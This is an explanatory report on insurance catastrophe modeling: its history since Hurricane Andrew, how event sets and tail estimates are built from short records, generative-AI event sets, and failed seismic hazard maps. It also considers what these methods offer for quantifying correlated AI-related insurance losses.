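# Insurance Catastrophe Modeling as a Template for Quantifying AI Risk

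## What catastrophe models are and why insurers adopted them after Hurricane Andrew

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters and estimates the loss each would cause to a set of insured assets. Insurers use these models for hurricanes, earthquakes, terrorism and pandemics. The results help them set prices, decide how many houses to cover on one stretch of coast, and work out how much money they must hold to survive a very bad year. The idea dates from the 1960s, but insurers mostly ignored it until August 1992, when Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami and cost them about twice the industry's assumed worst case. People who want to quantify the risk of AI catastrophes now look to this field. How much of its method carries over depends on how the models work and where they have gone wrong.

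### Averaging, and where it breaks down

An insurer collects a premium, the yearly price of a policy, from every customer and pays the claims of the few who have a loss. Most policies have a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer pays, and a limit, the most the insurer will pay.

Insurance works because misfortunes mostly strike people one at a time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance a year of a fire that costs $200,000. On average, 100 houses burn and the insurer pays $20 million, or $2,000 per insured house. A fire in one house has almost nothing to do with a fire across town, so the number of fires seldom strays far from 100. The standard deviation is about 10 fires, so in roughly 19 years out of 20, claims total between $16 million and $24 million. Insuring more houses makes total claims vary less relative to their size. The insurer can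 charge a little over $2,000 per house, plus expenses, and be fairly confident of covering its claims.

If the 10,000 houses were all on one stretch of coast and the risk were a hurricane instead of fires, with a 1% chance each year of doing $200,000 of damage to every house, the average annual loss would still be $20 million. But the insurer would pay nothing in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and $2 billion in the other. If the storm came in the third year, the insurer would have collected only about $60 million in premiums. Selling policies to another 10,000 houses on the same coast would just double the loss. Insurers use the term accumulation for many policies exposed to the same event, so that claims arrive together.

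The usual remedy is reinsurance, which is insurance bought by insurers. *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (Stipp, 1997) gives the example of a reinsurance group that covers a home insurer's disaster losses above $100 million, up to a limit of $400 million. A $250 million storm would then cost the home insurer $100 million and the reinsurers $150 million. Reinsurers can spread their risk by covering different disasters in different places, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. But insurers still have to decide how much reinsurance to buy, and reinsurers have to decide what to charge for it. Both need some idea of how large the rare losses could be.

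Past claims are a poor guide to catastrophe losses. Five years of claims on the 10,000 inland houses would include about 500 fires, enough to estimate a rate, but five years on the coast would most likely include no hurricane. Don Friedman described two more problems in *Insurance and the Natural Hazards* (1972). Properties change in number, type and value between disasters, and whether a past storm hit a town or a swamp is partly luck. He argued that an insurer should ask what the 1906 San Francisco earthquake would cost if it happened today. According to Clark's *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986), the earthquake caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, but some estimates for a repeat exceeded $30 billion, because adjusting for inflation leaves out most of a city's growth.

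A catastrophe model fills the gap with simulated disasters. It has four parts. The hazard part describes how often events happen and how strong they are at each place. The exposure part records the location, value and characteristics of the insured assets. The vulnerability part relates the strength of an event at a site to the share of value lost there. The financial part applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance to the damage to calculate what an insurer pays. For one simulated hurricane, the program might work out the wind speed at a $300,000 house, estimate a 30% loss, subtract a $5,000 deductible, and add the remaining $85,000 to the losses from every other house in the storm's path. Repeating this for thousands of simulated years produces a distribution of yearly losses. Kozlowski and Mathewson's *Measuring and Managing Catastrophe Risk* described much the same structure in 1995,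 and Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022) reported that the basic structure had not changed since the early models.

### A method with few customers

Friedman had come to the subject through weather statistics. According to a timeline by the US standards agency NIST, he was a graduate student on an MIT project that used Whirlwind I, one of the first high-speed computers, and then went to work for the insurer Travelers. He led one of the teams that Congress appointed in 1965 to study a national flood insurance fund, and he simulated floods because hardly any damage records existed for the country's more than fifty million dwellings. He later simulated hurricanes and earthquakes. In one exercise he shifted an intense hurricane's path across Louisiana from run to run to see how the loss changed with the storm's distance from the towns. *Foundation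 and Development of Natural Catastrophe Modeling*, a history of the field, calls him "arguably the chief pioneer" and says modelers have not properly recognized him.

Karen Clark eventually had more success with insurers. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2012), Commercial Union Assurance, where she worked in the mid-1980s, asked her to find its probable maximum losses, the largest losses a company should reasonably plan for. Underwriters then estimated these by rules of thumb. In a 1986 paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body of insurance mathematicians, Clark proposed simulation instead. She simulated 2,000 years of hurricanes for a hypothetical company with $7.2 billion of insured liabilities. The average annual loss was $9 million, but losses exceeded $10 million in one year out of five and $118 million, thirteen times the average, in one year out of a hundred. Most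 years' losses were well below the average, and many years had none, a pattern that can make a company complacent. Clark warned that after a run of quiet years, competitors would bid the catastrophe portion of the premium down to nothing, leaving no fund to cover the next storm.

She acknowledged that the model's distribution of long-run losses could not be checked directly: "There are no actual data to compare to the model output." Modelers could instead test the assumptions separately and trust the result as far as they trusted those assumptions. She could test the storm assumptions by comparing simulated hurricanes with the historical record. The damage factors, which came from engineering studies, were harder to test because this required comparing the model's estimates with actual losses from particular disasters, and such loss data were often unavailable. She argued for using the model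 anyway because insurers were making decisions about these losses every day and had no better estimator.

In 1987 Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in Boston. Its two main rivals were Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which started at Stanford University in the late 1980s, and EQECAT, which an earthquake-engineering firm set up in the mid-1990s. All three contributed to the book *Catastrophe modeling* as the leading firms. A handful of vendors still supply most of the market.

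AIR had only about 30 customers before Andrew, mostly reinsurers in London, Clark recalled in Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022). Primary insurers left it to their brokers to decide how much reinsurance they needed. Reinsurers had made money for decades and trusted their formulas. They asked for little data. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) reported that before the storm they received only premiums by state and line of business. These are a bad proxy for exposure. A state total doesn't show whether the houses are on the beach or a hundred miles inland, and if coastal policies are too cheap, premiums understate the danger where it is greatest.

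### Hurricane Andrew

Before Hurricane Andrew in 1992, insurers underestimated how much a hurricane could cost them. A 1986 study by the industry's research body, now the Insurance Research Council, traced two hypothetical $7 billion hurricanes through the insurance system. In 1989 Hurricane Hugo hit South Carolina and cost insurers about $4 billion, a record. Clark, writing in PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016), thought Hugo had made companies more complacent. It was reputed to be a direct hit on Charleston, but its strongest winds had come ashore to the north, along a thinly populated coast. The industry continued to believe that no hurricane could cost it more than $7 billion anywhere on the US coastline. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) puts the ceiling a little higher, citing the rating agency A. M. Best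 for the view, common among weather experts before 1992, that the worst case was under $10 billion. AIR's model was producing losses of more than $30 billion for a major hurricane striking Miami, but few people believed it.

Andrew made landfall near Homestead, south of Miami, early on 24 August 1992. AIR's model estimated losses of over $13 billion. Clark later wrote in *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today* that she needed a few hours to muster the courage to send out the estimate, partly because she did not fully believe it. Clients called after she faxed it to them. One Lloyd's underwriter asked of the area, "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base, how much can it be?" Another client bet her five pounds that losses would stay under $6 billion.

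Early estimates gave the sceptics some support at first. Twelve days after landfall, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported an estimate of $7.3 billion in insured damage in Florida. The industry took more than six months to grasp the full cost. The final figure was $15.5 billion, of which Verisk's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew* attributed $15 billion to Florida and the rest to Louisiana.

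AIR's estimate was about 16% low, which is very good next to an early estimate that missed half the loss. However, much of the story comes from Clark and from AIR, who had a product to sell, and their accounts differ in a way that affects how the forecast should be scored. Clark recalled saying that losses could exceed $13 billion, while Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, had them reaching "as high as" that. More important, AIR already knew where the storm had struck and roughly how strong it was. Its estimate was therefore a fairly hard test of exposure and vulnerability, but it did not test how often such storms arrive, which an insurer needs to know to set a price. Clark had also cautioned in her own paper against reading much into a single event, since the model was meant to project long-run average costs.

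Andrew's losses were not the result of especially bad luck, either. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, published in November 1992, Clark pointed out that the storm's top winds were nearly identical to Hugo's. The difference was that Andrew hit Dade County, which includes Miami and had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina, where Hugo landed. She later estimated that the insured loss would have been close to $60 billion if Andrew had come ashore about 50 miles farther north.

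Insurers that had never added up their coverage in a single county learned from Andrew how much they had at risk there. State Farm Fire & Casualty, the largest home insurer in the country, took a $4 billion loss that made it insolvent, and its parent had to rescue it. Counts of the insurers that failed outright range from eight to twelve, depending on the source and the definition of failure. Lecomte and Gahagan gave the fullest list, with nine companies that failed because of the storm itself. Eight were based in Florida, each with a surplus (assets beyond what it owed) of between $1.4 million and $4.4 million. The nine left more than $400 million in unpaid claims to a state guaranty fund, which raises its money by charging the surviving insurers. That charge, on top of its own storm losses, then caused a tenth company to fail.

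According to Stipp, most reinsurers had sold cover without any upper limit, reassured by the mid-1980s estimates that no disaster would reach $10 billion. They had also bought reinsurance from one another, so that company A passed a risk to B, B passed it to C, and C sold it back to A. Nobody could see the loop until large claims passed around it. After Andrew, reinsurers capped their cover, and catastrophe reinsurance prices rose by as much as 100%. In response, investors put $4 billion into eight new reinsurers in Bermuda, which had an estimated quarter of the market by 1997.

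The Bermuda companies built their business on catastrophe models. Two of them, Renaissance Re and CAT Ltd., each used half a dozen, some built in-house and others from AIR and RMS, because different models gave different totals for the same risks. Before agreeing to cover an Alabama insurer's hurricane losses, they could check whether the same simulated storms would hit both the new policy and business they already had. Older reinsurers followed and began asking for detailed exposure data. Gary Marchitello, a property broker quoted in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022), said underwriters saw at once that they "were putting out too much limit and were mispricing the risk."

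By early 1993, 39 insurers planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 Florida policies, partly because of new results from catastrophe models, according to Lecomte and Gahagan. The state responded with a moratorium on cancellations. When insurers later used model output to justify steep rate increases, Florida's insurance commissioner, Bill Nelson, vowed not to let consumers "become hostage to a computer." His suspicion had some basis, since the reinsurers conceded to Stipp that nobody had yet checked the models against many years of actual losses. But they argued that a model could still rank risks correctly even if its absolute numbers were wrong.

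### Why AI risk brings people here

AI losses seem to combine the same two problems that insurers failed to handle on the Florida coast. The claims record is short, and the exposure may be heavily shared. Many companies build their products on the same few foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models), so a single fault or attack could bring claims from thousands of otherwise unrelated policyholders. An insurer with customers in forty countries and twenty industries might look well diversified even though its policies are exposed to the same failure.

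The comparison is useful only if it shows whether the inputs for a model of AI risk exist. Clark had government records of 113 hurricanes that struck the United States between 1900 and 1985, engineering studies of wind damage, and property values by zip code. Before Andrew, the industry failed largely because it did not use what was available. For AI, someone must first list the possible events and justify a rate for each, find out which policyholders depend on which AI model, and relate the severity of a failure to money lost, often under policies written without AI in mind. The people who build, attack and defend AI systems also change what they do from month to month, whereas a hurricane's track does not depend on who has bought insurance.

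Reinsurers defend the models by arguing that rankings can be right even when totals are wrong. This holds only when a model errs the same way on every risk being compared, as it might by underestimating wind damage to wooden houses everywhere. If the error affects one portfolio but not another, the ranking may be wrong too.

A partial model may still be very useful. Insurers failed in 1992 in large part because they did not know how much property they covered in and around Dade County. An accurate total would have alarmed them, even without an estimate of how often a storm like Andrew comes. An insurer that cannot justify an estimate of how often AI will fail could at least find out how many of its customers would file claims if one widely used model failed on a single day.

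## Building the event set from a short record

The hazard part of a catastrophe model contains an event set, a list of simulated events and their annual rates of occurrence. To build one for US hurricanes, a modeler fits probability distributions to the storms on record and draws new storms from them. Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* describes catalogs of tens of thousands of simulated events. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, puts the number of historical events behind such a set at a few hundred. Most of the storms that could bankrupt an insurer are not in the historical record.

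### From the landfall record to simulated years

The US National Hurricane Center's HURDAT2 database lists the position and strength of each known Atlantic storm at six-hour intervals back to 1851. Entries from before weather radar and satellites are unreliable for storms that stayed at sea, but much more reliable for landfalls.

The modeler first needs a rate. The 113 US landfalls between 1900 and 1985 that Clark used for her 1986 paper work out at 1.31 a year. The usual next step is the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of k events in a year if events happen independently at a constant average rate λ:

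P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

At an average of 1.31 landfalls a year, about 27% of years have no landfall and about 4% have four or more. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so the national rate estimated from 113 storms has a standard error of about 9%. Local rates are much less certain. If four of those storms hit one county, the standard error is two storms, or half the estimate.

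In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but yearly hurricane counts may vary more than that. Webber (2025), in *Empirical Evidence for Gulf of Mexico Hurricane Landfall Dispersion*, reports a mean of 6.42 Atlantic hurricanes a year for 1950 to 2024 and a variance of 7.16, with single years ranging from two to 14. He interprets the difference as clustering, since some years favour hurricanes more than others. A modeler can allow for this by drawing each year's rate from a gamma distribution and then drawing the number of storms from a Poisson distribution with that rate. The yearly counts then follow a negative binomial distribution, whose variance exceeds its mean. The counts alone are weak evidence of clustering, because 75 years of purely Poisson seasons would show at least this much excess variance nearly one time in four. The argument for clustering rests more on what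 meteorologists know about how conditions for storms differ from year to year.

Webber, who works for the insurer Brit, divided the Gulf coast into 24 segments of 93 km. Using every season from 1851 to 2022, he counted how often two hurricanes made landfall in the same or neighbouring segments, and compared the counts with 10,000 random reshufflings of the record. Repeat hits on the same stretch of coast were rarer than expected by chance, possibly because a hurricane stirs up cold water that weakens the next one. When he grouped the segments into 556 km regions, hits on neighbouring regions were more common than expected by chance. He calls both results "likely", but on his scale that word covers anything beyond the 66th percentile of the random results, a threshold that chance alone would pass about a third of the time.

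Clustering matters to an insurer even when it leaves the average annual loss unchanged, because a second hurricane in the same season may arrive after the first has used up the reinsurance.

The modeler next fits a distribution to a measure of storm intensity, such as the lowest air pressure at the storm's centre, and lets it vary along the coast because the water off Florida is warmer than the water off New England. A track model then starts each simulated storm in a place where storms form and moves it in short steps, each combining the average motion of past storms in that area with a random amount. The storm strengthens or weakens along the way and decays over land. A wind-field formula converts central pressure, forward speed and the distance from the centre to the strongest winds into a wind speed at every site. The vulnerability part of the model uses the highest wind at each site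 over the storm's life.

Two reasonable methods can give different storms from the same track. *Learning a Stochastic Differential Equation Model of Tropical Cyclone Intensification* (2026) describes a model, learned from data, of how storms gain and lose strength. The study generated 100 intensity histories for every recorded track from 1979 to 2015 and compared the model with FAST, an open-source simulator. The learned model made storms somewhat too strong, and FAST made them somewhat too weak. Damage rises steeply with wind speed, so a modest difference in wind produces a larger difference in estimated losses.

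The program draws the number of storms for one simulated year, gives each storm a starting point, a track and a strength, and then moves on to the next year. STORM, a public data set, contains 10,000 years of simulated hurricanes. *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (2026) uses it to study a contract that pays when a strong enough hurricane passes within 50 km of a building.

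### When the record holds no event at all

Suppose no category 5 hurricane has hit a stretch of coast in n years. If the annual chance of one is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, the chance of such a record would be less than 5%.

A 150-year record with no category 5 storm rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. Insurers care about losses with return periods of 200 or 250 years, and if the true rate were one in 250 years, a 150-year record would still contain no such storm 55% of the time. It would take 750 years without a category 5 storm to lower the bound to one in 250. The calculation also assumes that the rate stayed constant and that someone would have recorded any such storm. The same arithmetic applies to a fault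 with no large earthquake on record.

A coast with few recorded landfalls may therefore have a low risk, or it may have been lucky. *Statistical modelling of tropical cyclone tracks* notes that, over 54 years, randomness affects the observed rate most on such stretches of coast. It suggests that property insurance there should perhaps cost more than the low rate alone would imply.

### Calibrating the tail

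Where there are some large events, modelers can fit a curve to them and extend it. They pick a high threshold and look only at how far events exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses above a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that an excess is larger than y is

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail thins. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive shape gives a heavier tail with no upper limit, while a negative shape limits how large an event can be.

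If events pass the threshold r times a year, the excess with a return period of T years is (σ/ξ)((rT)^ξ − 1), or σ ln(rT) when the shape ξ is zero. The table gives the excess in units of σ for r = 0.2, or one such event every five years.

| Return period | Shape 0 | Shape 0.3 | Shape 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 years | 3.0 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 250 years | 3.9 | 7.4 | 12.1 |
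| 1,000 years | 5.3 | 13.0 | 26.3 |

With the threshold and scale both set at $1 billion, the 250-year loss is $4.9 billion, $8.4 billion or $13.1 billion, depending on the shape parameter. The three estimates are fairly close at 25 years, where there is some data.

The record is too short to determine which curve is right. At 0.2 events a year, 150 years yield about 30 excesses. The usual large-sample formula for the standard error of the fitted shape is (1 + ξ)/√n, which gives 0.24 for a shape of 0.3 and 30 excesses. One standard error either way covers 0.06 to 0.54, nearly the whole range in the table. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 680 excesses, or more than 3,000 years of records.

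Once the modeler has chosen a curve, calibrating the event set to it mostly means changing the events' rates. If the simulated storms exceed some wind speed twice as often as they would under the fitted curve, the modeler can halve the rates of those storms without changing the storms themselves.

### Bringing in information from outside the record

Physics can narrow the range of shapes. A hurricane draws its energy from warm water, and the temperatures of the sea surface and of the air high above it set an upper limit on its winds. A fit with an upper limit has a negative shape. At −0.2, for example, no excess can be larger than five scale units, and the 250-year excess falls to 2.7. This assumes that the theory has the limit right. The limit also applies only to wind, and a storm well below it can be ruinous if it crosses Miami.

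Weather models can also supply storms that the record lacks. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) simulated Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, and made small changes to the initial weather until the storm ended up much like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US East Coast in 2012. The altered Fiona had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, and they found similar outcomes for four other hurricanes. Such storms are possible if the weather model is sound, but the method doesn't show how often they would occur, because the researchers searched for a bad outcome instead of sampling at random.

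Sediment extends the record by thousands of years. When a storm surge overtops a beach, it washes sand into the lake or marsh behind. Geologists drill cores there, date the sand layers and count the severe storms. Two thousand years without a layer would lower the 3/n bound to 0.0015. This bound holds only if the beach stayed about the same height, every severe storm left a layer, and the past climate is a fair guide to next year's.

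Pooling uses records from more places to make up for having few years of data. Ten stretches of coast with 150 quiet years each would give 1,500 years of data, and an upper bound of 0.002 on the annual rate, if they shared the same true rate and storms hit them independently. Neighbouring coasts don't quite meet either condition. A track model for the whole Atlantic pools less heavily because it also uses storms that passed nearby without making landfall. *Predicting hurricane regional landfall rates* compares track models with simple local counts on data for 1950 to 2003 and describes the result as the first rigorous justification for using track models. The gains should be largest on short stretches of coast with few landfalls. The comparison treats the climate as steady, although hurricane activity rose and fell over those decades.

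When nothing else is available, modelers can ask experts for a rate and a range. A careful elicitation includes test questions with known answers and gives more weight to the experts whose ranges contained the truth about as often as they claimed. Modelers who weight experts this way assume that skill on the test questions carries over to questions nobody can check. A dozen experts who all learned from the same 150-year record are also far from a dozen independent sources.

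### How uncertain are the 100-year and 250-year figures?

Part of the error comes from the landfall rate. *Predicting landfalling hurricane numbers from basin hurricane numbers* estimates from 1950–2005 data that 25.4% of Atlantic hurricanes reach the US coast, with a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. For hurricanes of category 3 and above, the share is 24.0%, with a standard error of 5.7 points. If only the overall share is uncertain, a modeled 1-in-100-year loss could easily be a 1-in-81-year or 1-in-130-year loss. The published error may be too large, because it matches the result of treating each of the 56 years as a single trial. Treating each of the roughly 350 hurricanes as a trial would reduce the error to about 2.3 points and narrow the range to between 1 in 92 and 1 in 110 years.

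The size of the rarest events is harder to estimate, even where people have measured carefully for decades. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026), the US weather agency NOAA revised its Texas rainfall estimates in 2018 to include Hurricane Harvey, which had flooded Houston the year before. The estimated 100-year, 24-hour rainfall around Houston rose by more than 3 inches, which made it comparable to the 16 to 19 inches that older maps had given for a 500-year storm. An insurer that trusted the old maps would have thought such rain about five times rarer than the new estimate implies. A loss estimate would also include errors in damage and exposure.

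Simulating more years reduces sampling noise but does not correct errors in the fitted distributions. In a set of 10,000 years, about 40 should have a loss above the true 250-year level, but that number will vary by about six, or 16%, from one set to another. With 50,000 years, it is 200 plus or minus 14, or 7%. An insurer can reduce this noise as far as it likes by simulating more years, but the extra years all come from the same fitted distributions. If the true shape parameter is 0.3 and the modeler used 0, a longer simulation gives a more precise estimate of $4.9 billion when the correct figure is $8.4 billion.

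*Bangladesh's Amplified Coastal Storm Tide Hazard from Tropical Cyclones* (2023) used synthetic cyclones from a range of climate models to estimate return periods for storm tides, the combined height of tide and surge. The researchers repeatedly fitted a generalized Pareto curve to resampled data to see how much the curve varied. The fitting error was minor compared with the disagreement between climate models, which simulating more storms from any one model would not reduce.

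To reflect doubt about the parameters, a modeler can choose weights for the possible values and draw new parameters for each simulated year. If one third of the years use each of the three shapes in the table, the 250-year excess is 7.8 scale units, close to the middle column. The 1,000-year excess is 16.1, well above the middle column's 13.0, because most of the extreme years come from the heaviest tail.

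### Event sets from generative AI

Some modelers now use generative AI to produce the extra years. Most of these systems are diffusion models, the kind of program behind AI image generators. They learn to remove noise added to real examples, and can then turn pure noise into new examples.

Fathom is a British flood-modeling firm that the reinsurer Swiss Re bought in December 2023. Van Rees (2026), in *Swiss Re integrates Fathom data into its internal view of flood risk*, reported that the two companies were building 50,000-year flood event sets for Swiss Re's own catastrophe model. Running a full climate model for that long would take too much computing. Marshall, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Fast emulation of climate models for precipitation and flood impact modelling*, describe Fathom's substitute, a video-diffusion model that they trained on European output from CESM2, an established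 climate model. It generates daily weather on a grid of about 100 km, with each step based on earlier ones, and stays stable over runs of several decades.

Addor, Hoch and colleagues (2026), in *Generating extreme floods using multi-millennial high-resolution simulations*, describe the rest of the chain for the United Kingdom. A second diffusion model, trained on reanalysis data (past weather that a forecasting model has reconstructed from observations), refines the simulated weather to a grid of about 10 km. A river model then simulates the resulting floods. They report that the chain reproduces the frequency and severity of events, but they give no numbers in their conference abstract.

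Fathom trained the first model on roughly 1,000 simulated years, according to *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. At any one place, 1,000 years contain about four floods at or above the 250-year level. A 50,000-year set contains about 200, all generated from what the network learned from those 1,000 years. The larger set still offers more than rain gauges alone, because the climate model adds physics and many more years of weather. But if that model, CESM2, makes severe storms too weak over Britain, a network that copies it well will too.

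Verisk applies AI to a physics-based climate model in a different way. According to its *AI in catastrophe modeling*, one AI step corrects the model's output so that the frequency and intensity of extremes match observations, and a generative step then adds fine local detail. Verisk also uses AI to create storm footprints and rainfall events, and The Decoder reports that the company now models extreme wind and rain together instead of one after the other. Verisk promises physics-based guardrails and expert checks in *AI in catastrophe modeling* but gives no test results there. The correction also reintroduces the original problem, because the observed frequency of extremes comes from the same short record.

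Such models can invent weather that could not happen. Oliver Wing, Fathom's chief scientist, warned that "you can hallucinate some absolute slop using these techniques." *Geospatial Diffusion-based Evolution Synthesis (GeoDES) for Storm-Centered Weather Augmentation* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf video model, when used to generate the most extreme North Atlantic winter-type storms, matched their high winds but gave them 36 times the natural amount of fine-scale energy. A general video model is a weak stand-in for one built for weather, but the result shows that a generated storm can have the right peak wind and still be wrong in other respects.

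AI weather models can also make extremes too mild. *Forecasting What Has Never Happened* (Nguyen and Orfanos, 2026) found that they often smooth out peak intensities, which drive catastrophe losses. Gao ran NVIDIA's FourCastNet forecasting model on its own output for 50 simulated years and counted 2,157 cyclones over and around North America, at a computing cost of about $130. The storms were too weak, which he attributes to blurred peaks in the reanalysis data used to build the model, and he did not test the set for insurance use. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found more encouraging results across 178 tropical cyclones. Two AI models that weather agencies run operationally improved on a leading conventional forecast by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But a forecast starts from a real storm a few days old, whereas an event set also requires an estimate of how often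 such storms arise.

It is still unclear whether a model can simulate events more extreme than any in its training data. Tsao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast a category 5 storm. Their own system, StormGen, did better on rainfall. They trained it on storms over southeast Texas, leaving out the 96 most extreme storm sequences, including Harvey, and then gave it the opening hours of each of those sequences. For a typical sequence, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its peak intensity.

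However, they had also told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, so the test could not show how often such storms occur. The system tends to make storms too long and too wet. For two watersheds north of downtown Houston, its median rainfall for 24 hours of Harvey was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues conclude that the generated storms should be treated as scenarios rather than years of record, and that they need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return periods.

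Removing impossible storms from an event set is difficult because a filter that rejects anything unlike the record will also reject the unprecedented storms that the insurer wanted the model for. It is safer to check the physics, such as whether a storm's winds fit its central pressure or whether the air could have held enough moisture to produce its rainfall. These checks can show that a storm is possible, but its annual rate has to be estimated another way.

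## How seismic hazard maps failed in Wenchuan, Christchurch and Tohoku

Earthquake modelers have as short a record to work from as hurricane modelers, and the largest earthquakes are further apart in time. For the hazard part of a catastrophe model, they usually use probabilistic seismic hazard assessment, a method that governments also use for building codes. Between 2008 and 2011, earthquakes in China, New Zealand and Japan shook the ground much harder than published maps had indicated. Each time, the mapmakers had made wrong assumptions about the faults. Seismologists still disagree about whether such errors are common enough to discredit the maps.

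### From faults to a rate of shaking

The method began in the 1960s, when the engineer Allin Cornell was trying to decide how much shaking a small earth-fill dam in Turkey should withstand, according to *A Dispassionate View of Seismic-Hazard Assessment* (2013). In *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (1968), Cornell objected that the single numbers seismologists gave engineers, such as the "maximum credible" intensity, were badly defined and didn't show how quickly the risk fell as the shaking got stronger. He wanted a curve with a return period for every level of shaking.

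To build the curve, a modeler lists the sources, meaning every fault or zone whose earthquakes could shake the site, and estimates how often each one produces an earthquake. The Gutenberg-Richter law then divides those earthquakes among magnitudes:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the source is, and b is the slope. The slope is usually close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The modeler also sets a maximum magnitude, above which the rate is zero.

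A ground-motion relation estimates the shaking at the site from the magnitude and the distance. Cornell used I = c₁ + c₂M − c₃ ln R, where I is intensity (a scale of felt effects and damage), R is the distance to the earthquake's starting point, and the constants come from past earthquakes. Current relations also include the scatter around the average. The last step adds everything up:

λ(x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ P(X > x | m, r) fᵢ(m) gᵢ(r) dm dr

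Here νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes from source i, and f and g are the distributions of their magnitudes and distances. The modeler multiplies each source's yearly number of earthquakes by the share that would shake the site harder than x, then adds the results for all sources to get λ, the annual rate of exceeding x. If earthquakes follow a Poisson process, the chance of at least one exceedance in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Many national maps show the shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of 475 years.

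Cornell's worked example was a site in Turkey, 40 km from a 650 km fault system that produced an earthquake above magnitude 5 about once in ten years. The intensity with a return period of T years was 0.98 ln(6.9T), or 6.4 for 100 years and 8.7 for 1,000. Halving the risk meant designing for an intensity about 0.7 units higher.

That example had no upper limit on magnitude, and the effect of adding one is easy to miss. Suppose a region averages one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more a year, with a slope of 1. It should then average one of magnitude 9 or more every 1,000 years. If the modeler sets the maximum at 8.5, the model never produces a magnitude-9 earthquake, however many years it simulates. The limit removes only about three in a thousand of the earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, so the rest of the model still matches the record. The mistake is also unlikely to show up in the record,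 since a century can easily pass without a magnitude-9 earthquake, just as it can without a category 5 hurricane on one stretch of coast.

Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, describe a simulation of the same problem that generated 10,000 earthquake histories, each half as long as the average gap between earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. No such earthquake occurred in 46% of them, which would tempt a mapmaker to set the maximum magnitude too low. Another 52% contained exactly one, which made large earthquakes look twice as frequent as they were.

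### What the mapmakers got wrong

The magnitude 7.9 Wenchuan earthquake killed more than 80,000 people in Sichuan, China, in May 2008. It occurred on the Longmenshan fault, where instruments had recorded few earthquakes. An earlier US Geological Survey map put the level of shaking expected to be exceeded there once every 475 years, on average, below 16% of the acceleration of gravity (0.16 g), too little to damage many buildings. An instrument at Wolong, near the epicentre, recorded almost 1 g.

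Before the Wenchuan earthquake, satellite positioning had shown the two sides of the fault moving at 1 to 3 mm a year. At that rate, three metres of slip takes 1,000 to 3,000 years to build up, so a few decades without a large earthquake were little evidence that the fault was safe. Stein and colleagues point out that the fault had apparently gone about a thousand years without a large earthquake, long enough to store the energy for one of about magnitude 8. Insurers paid only a few hundred million dollars because few of the damaged buildings had earthquake cover.

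New Zealand's hazard map did not include the fault west of Christchurch that broke in a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in September 2010, because nobody had recognised it. On 22 February 2011, a magnitude 6.3 aftershock struck almost beneath the city and killed 185 people. Instruments in the city centre recorded horizontal accelerations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 g, and one near the fault recorded a vertical acceleration of 2.2 g. Stein and Friedrich (2014) wrote that the shaking was much stronger than the map had predicted for the next 10,000 years.

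Hazard models usually include a low background rate for earthquakes on unknown faults, so a map can show some hazard even where a fault is missing from the model. But modelers also tend to remove aftershocks from the record, because aftershocks cluster and a Poisson process assumes earthquakes occur independently. A long-term map made this way would show the same hazard for Christchurch in January 2011 as a year earlier, even though a large earthquake had recently occurred nearby and aftershocks were continuing.

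Insurers lost well over $10 billion in the February earthquake, and liquefaction caused much of the damage. When strong shaking hits loose, waterlogged sand, the pressure of the water between the grains rises until the ground behaves like a liquid. Houses tilted and sank, pipes broke, and silt came up through streets and gardens. A house could survive the shaking and still be a total loss because the land under it had failed. The government later bought thousands of properties on land it judged uneconomic to repair.

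Loss models of the time handled liquefaction poorly. Most estimated damage mainly from the strength of shaking, with at best a coarse adjustment for soil. But liquefaction also depends on the depth of the water table and on layers of sand that can change from one street to the next, so an insurer that recorded only a property's postcode could not capture these differences. A typical model also treated each earthquake as if it struck undamaged ground, although some Christchurch suburbs liquefied several times in 2010 and 2011.

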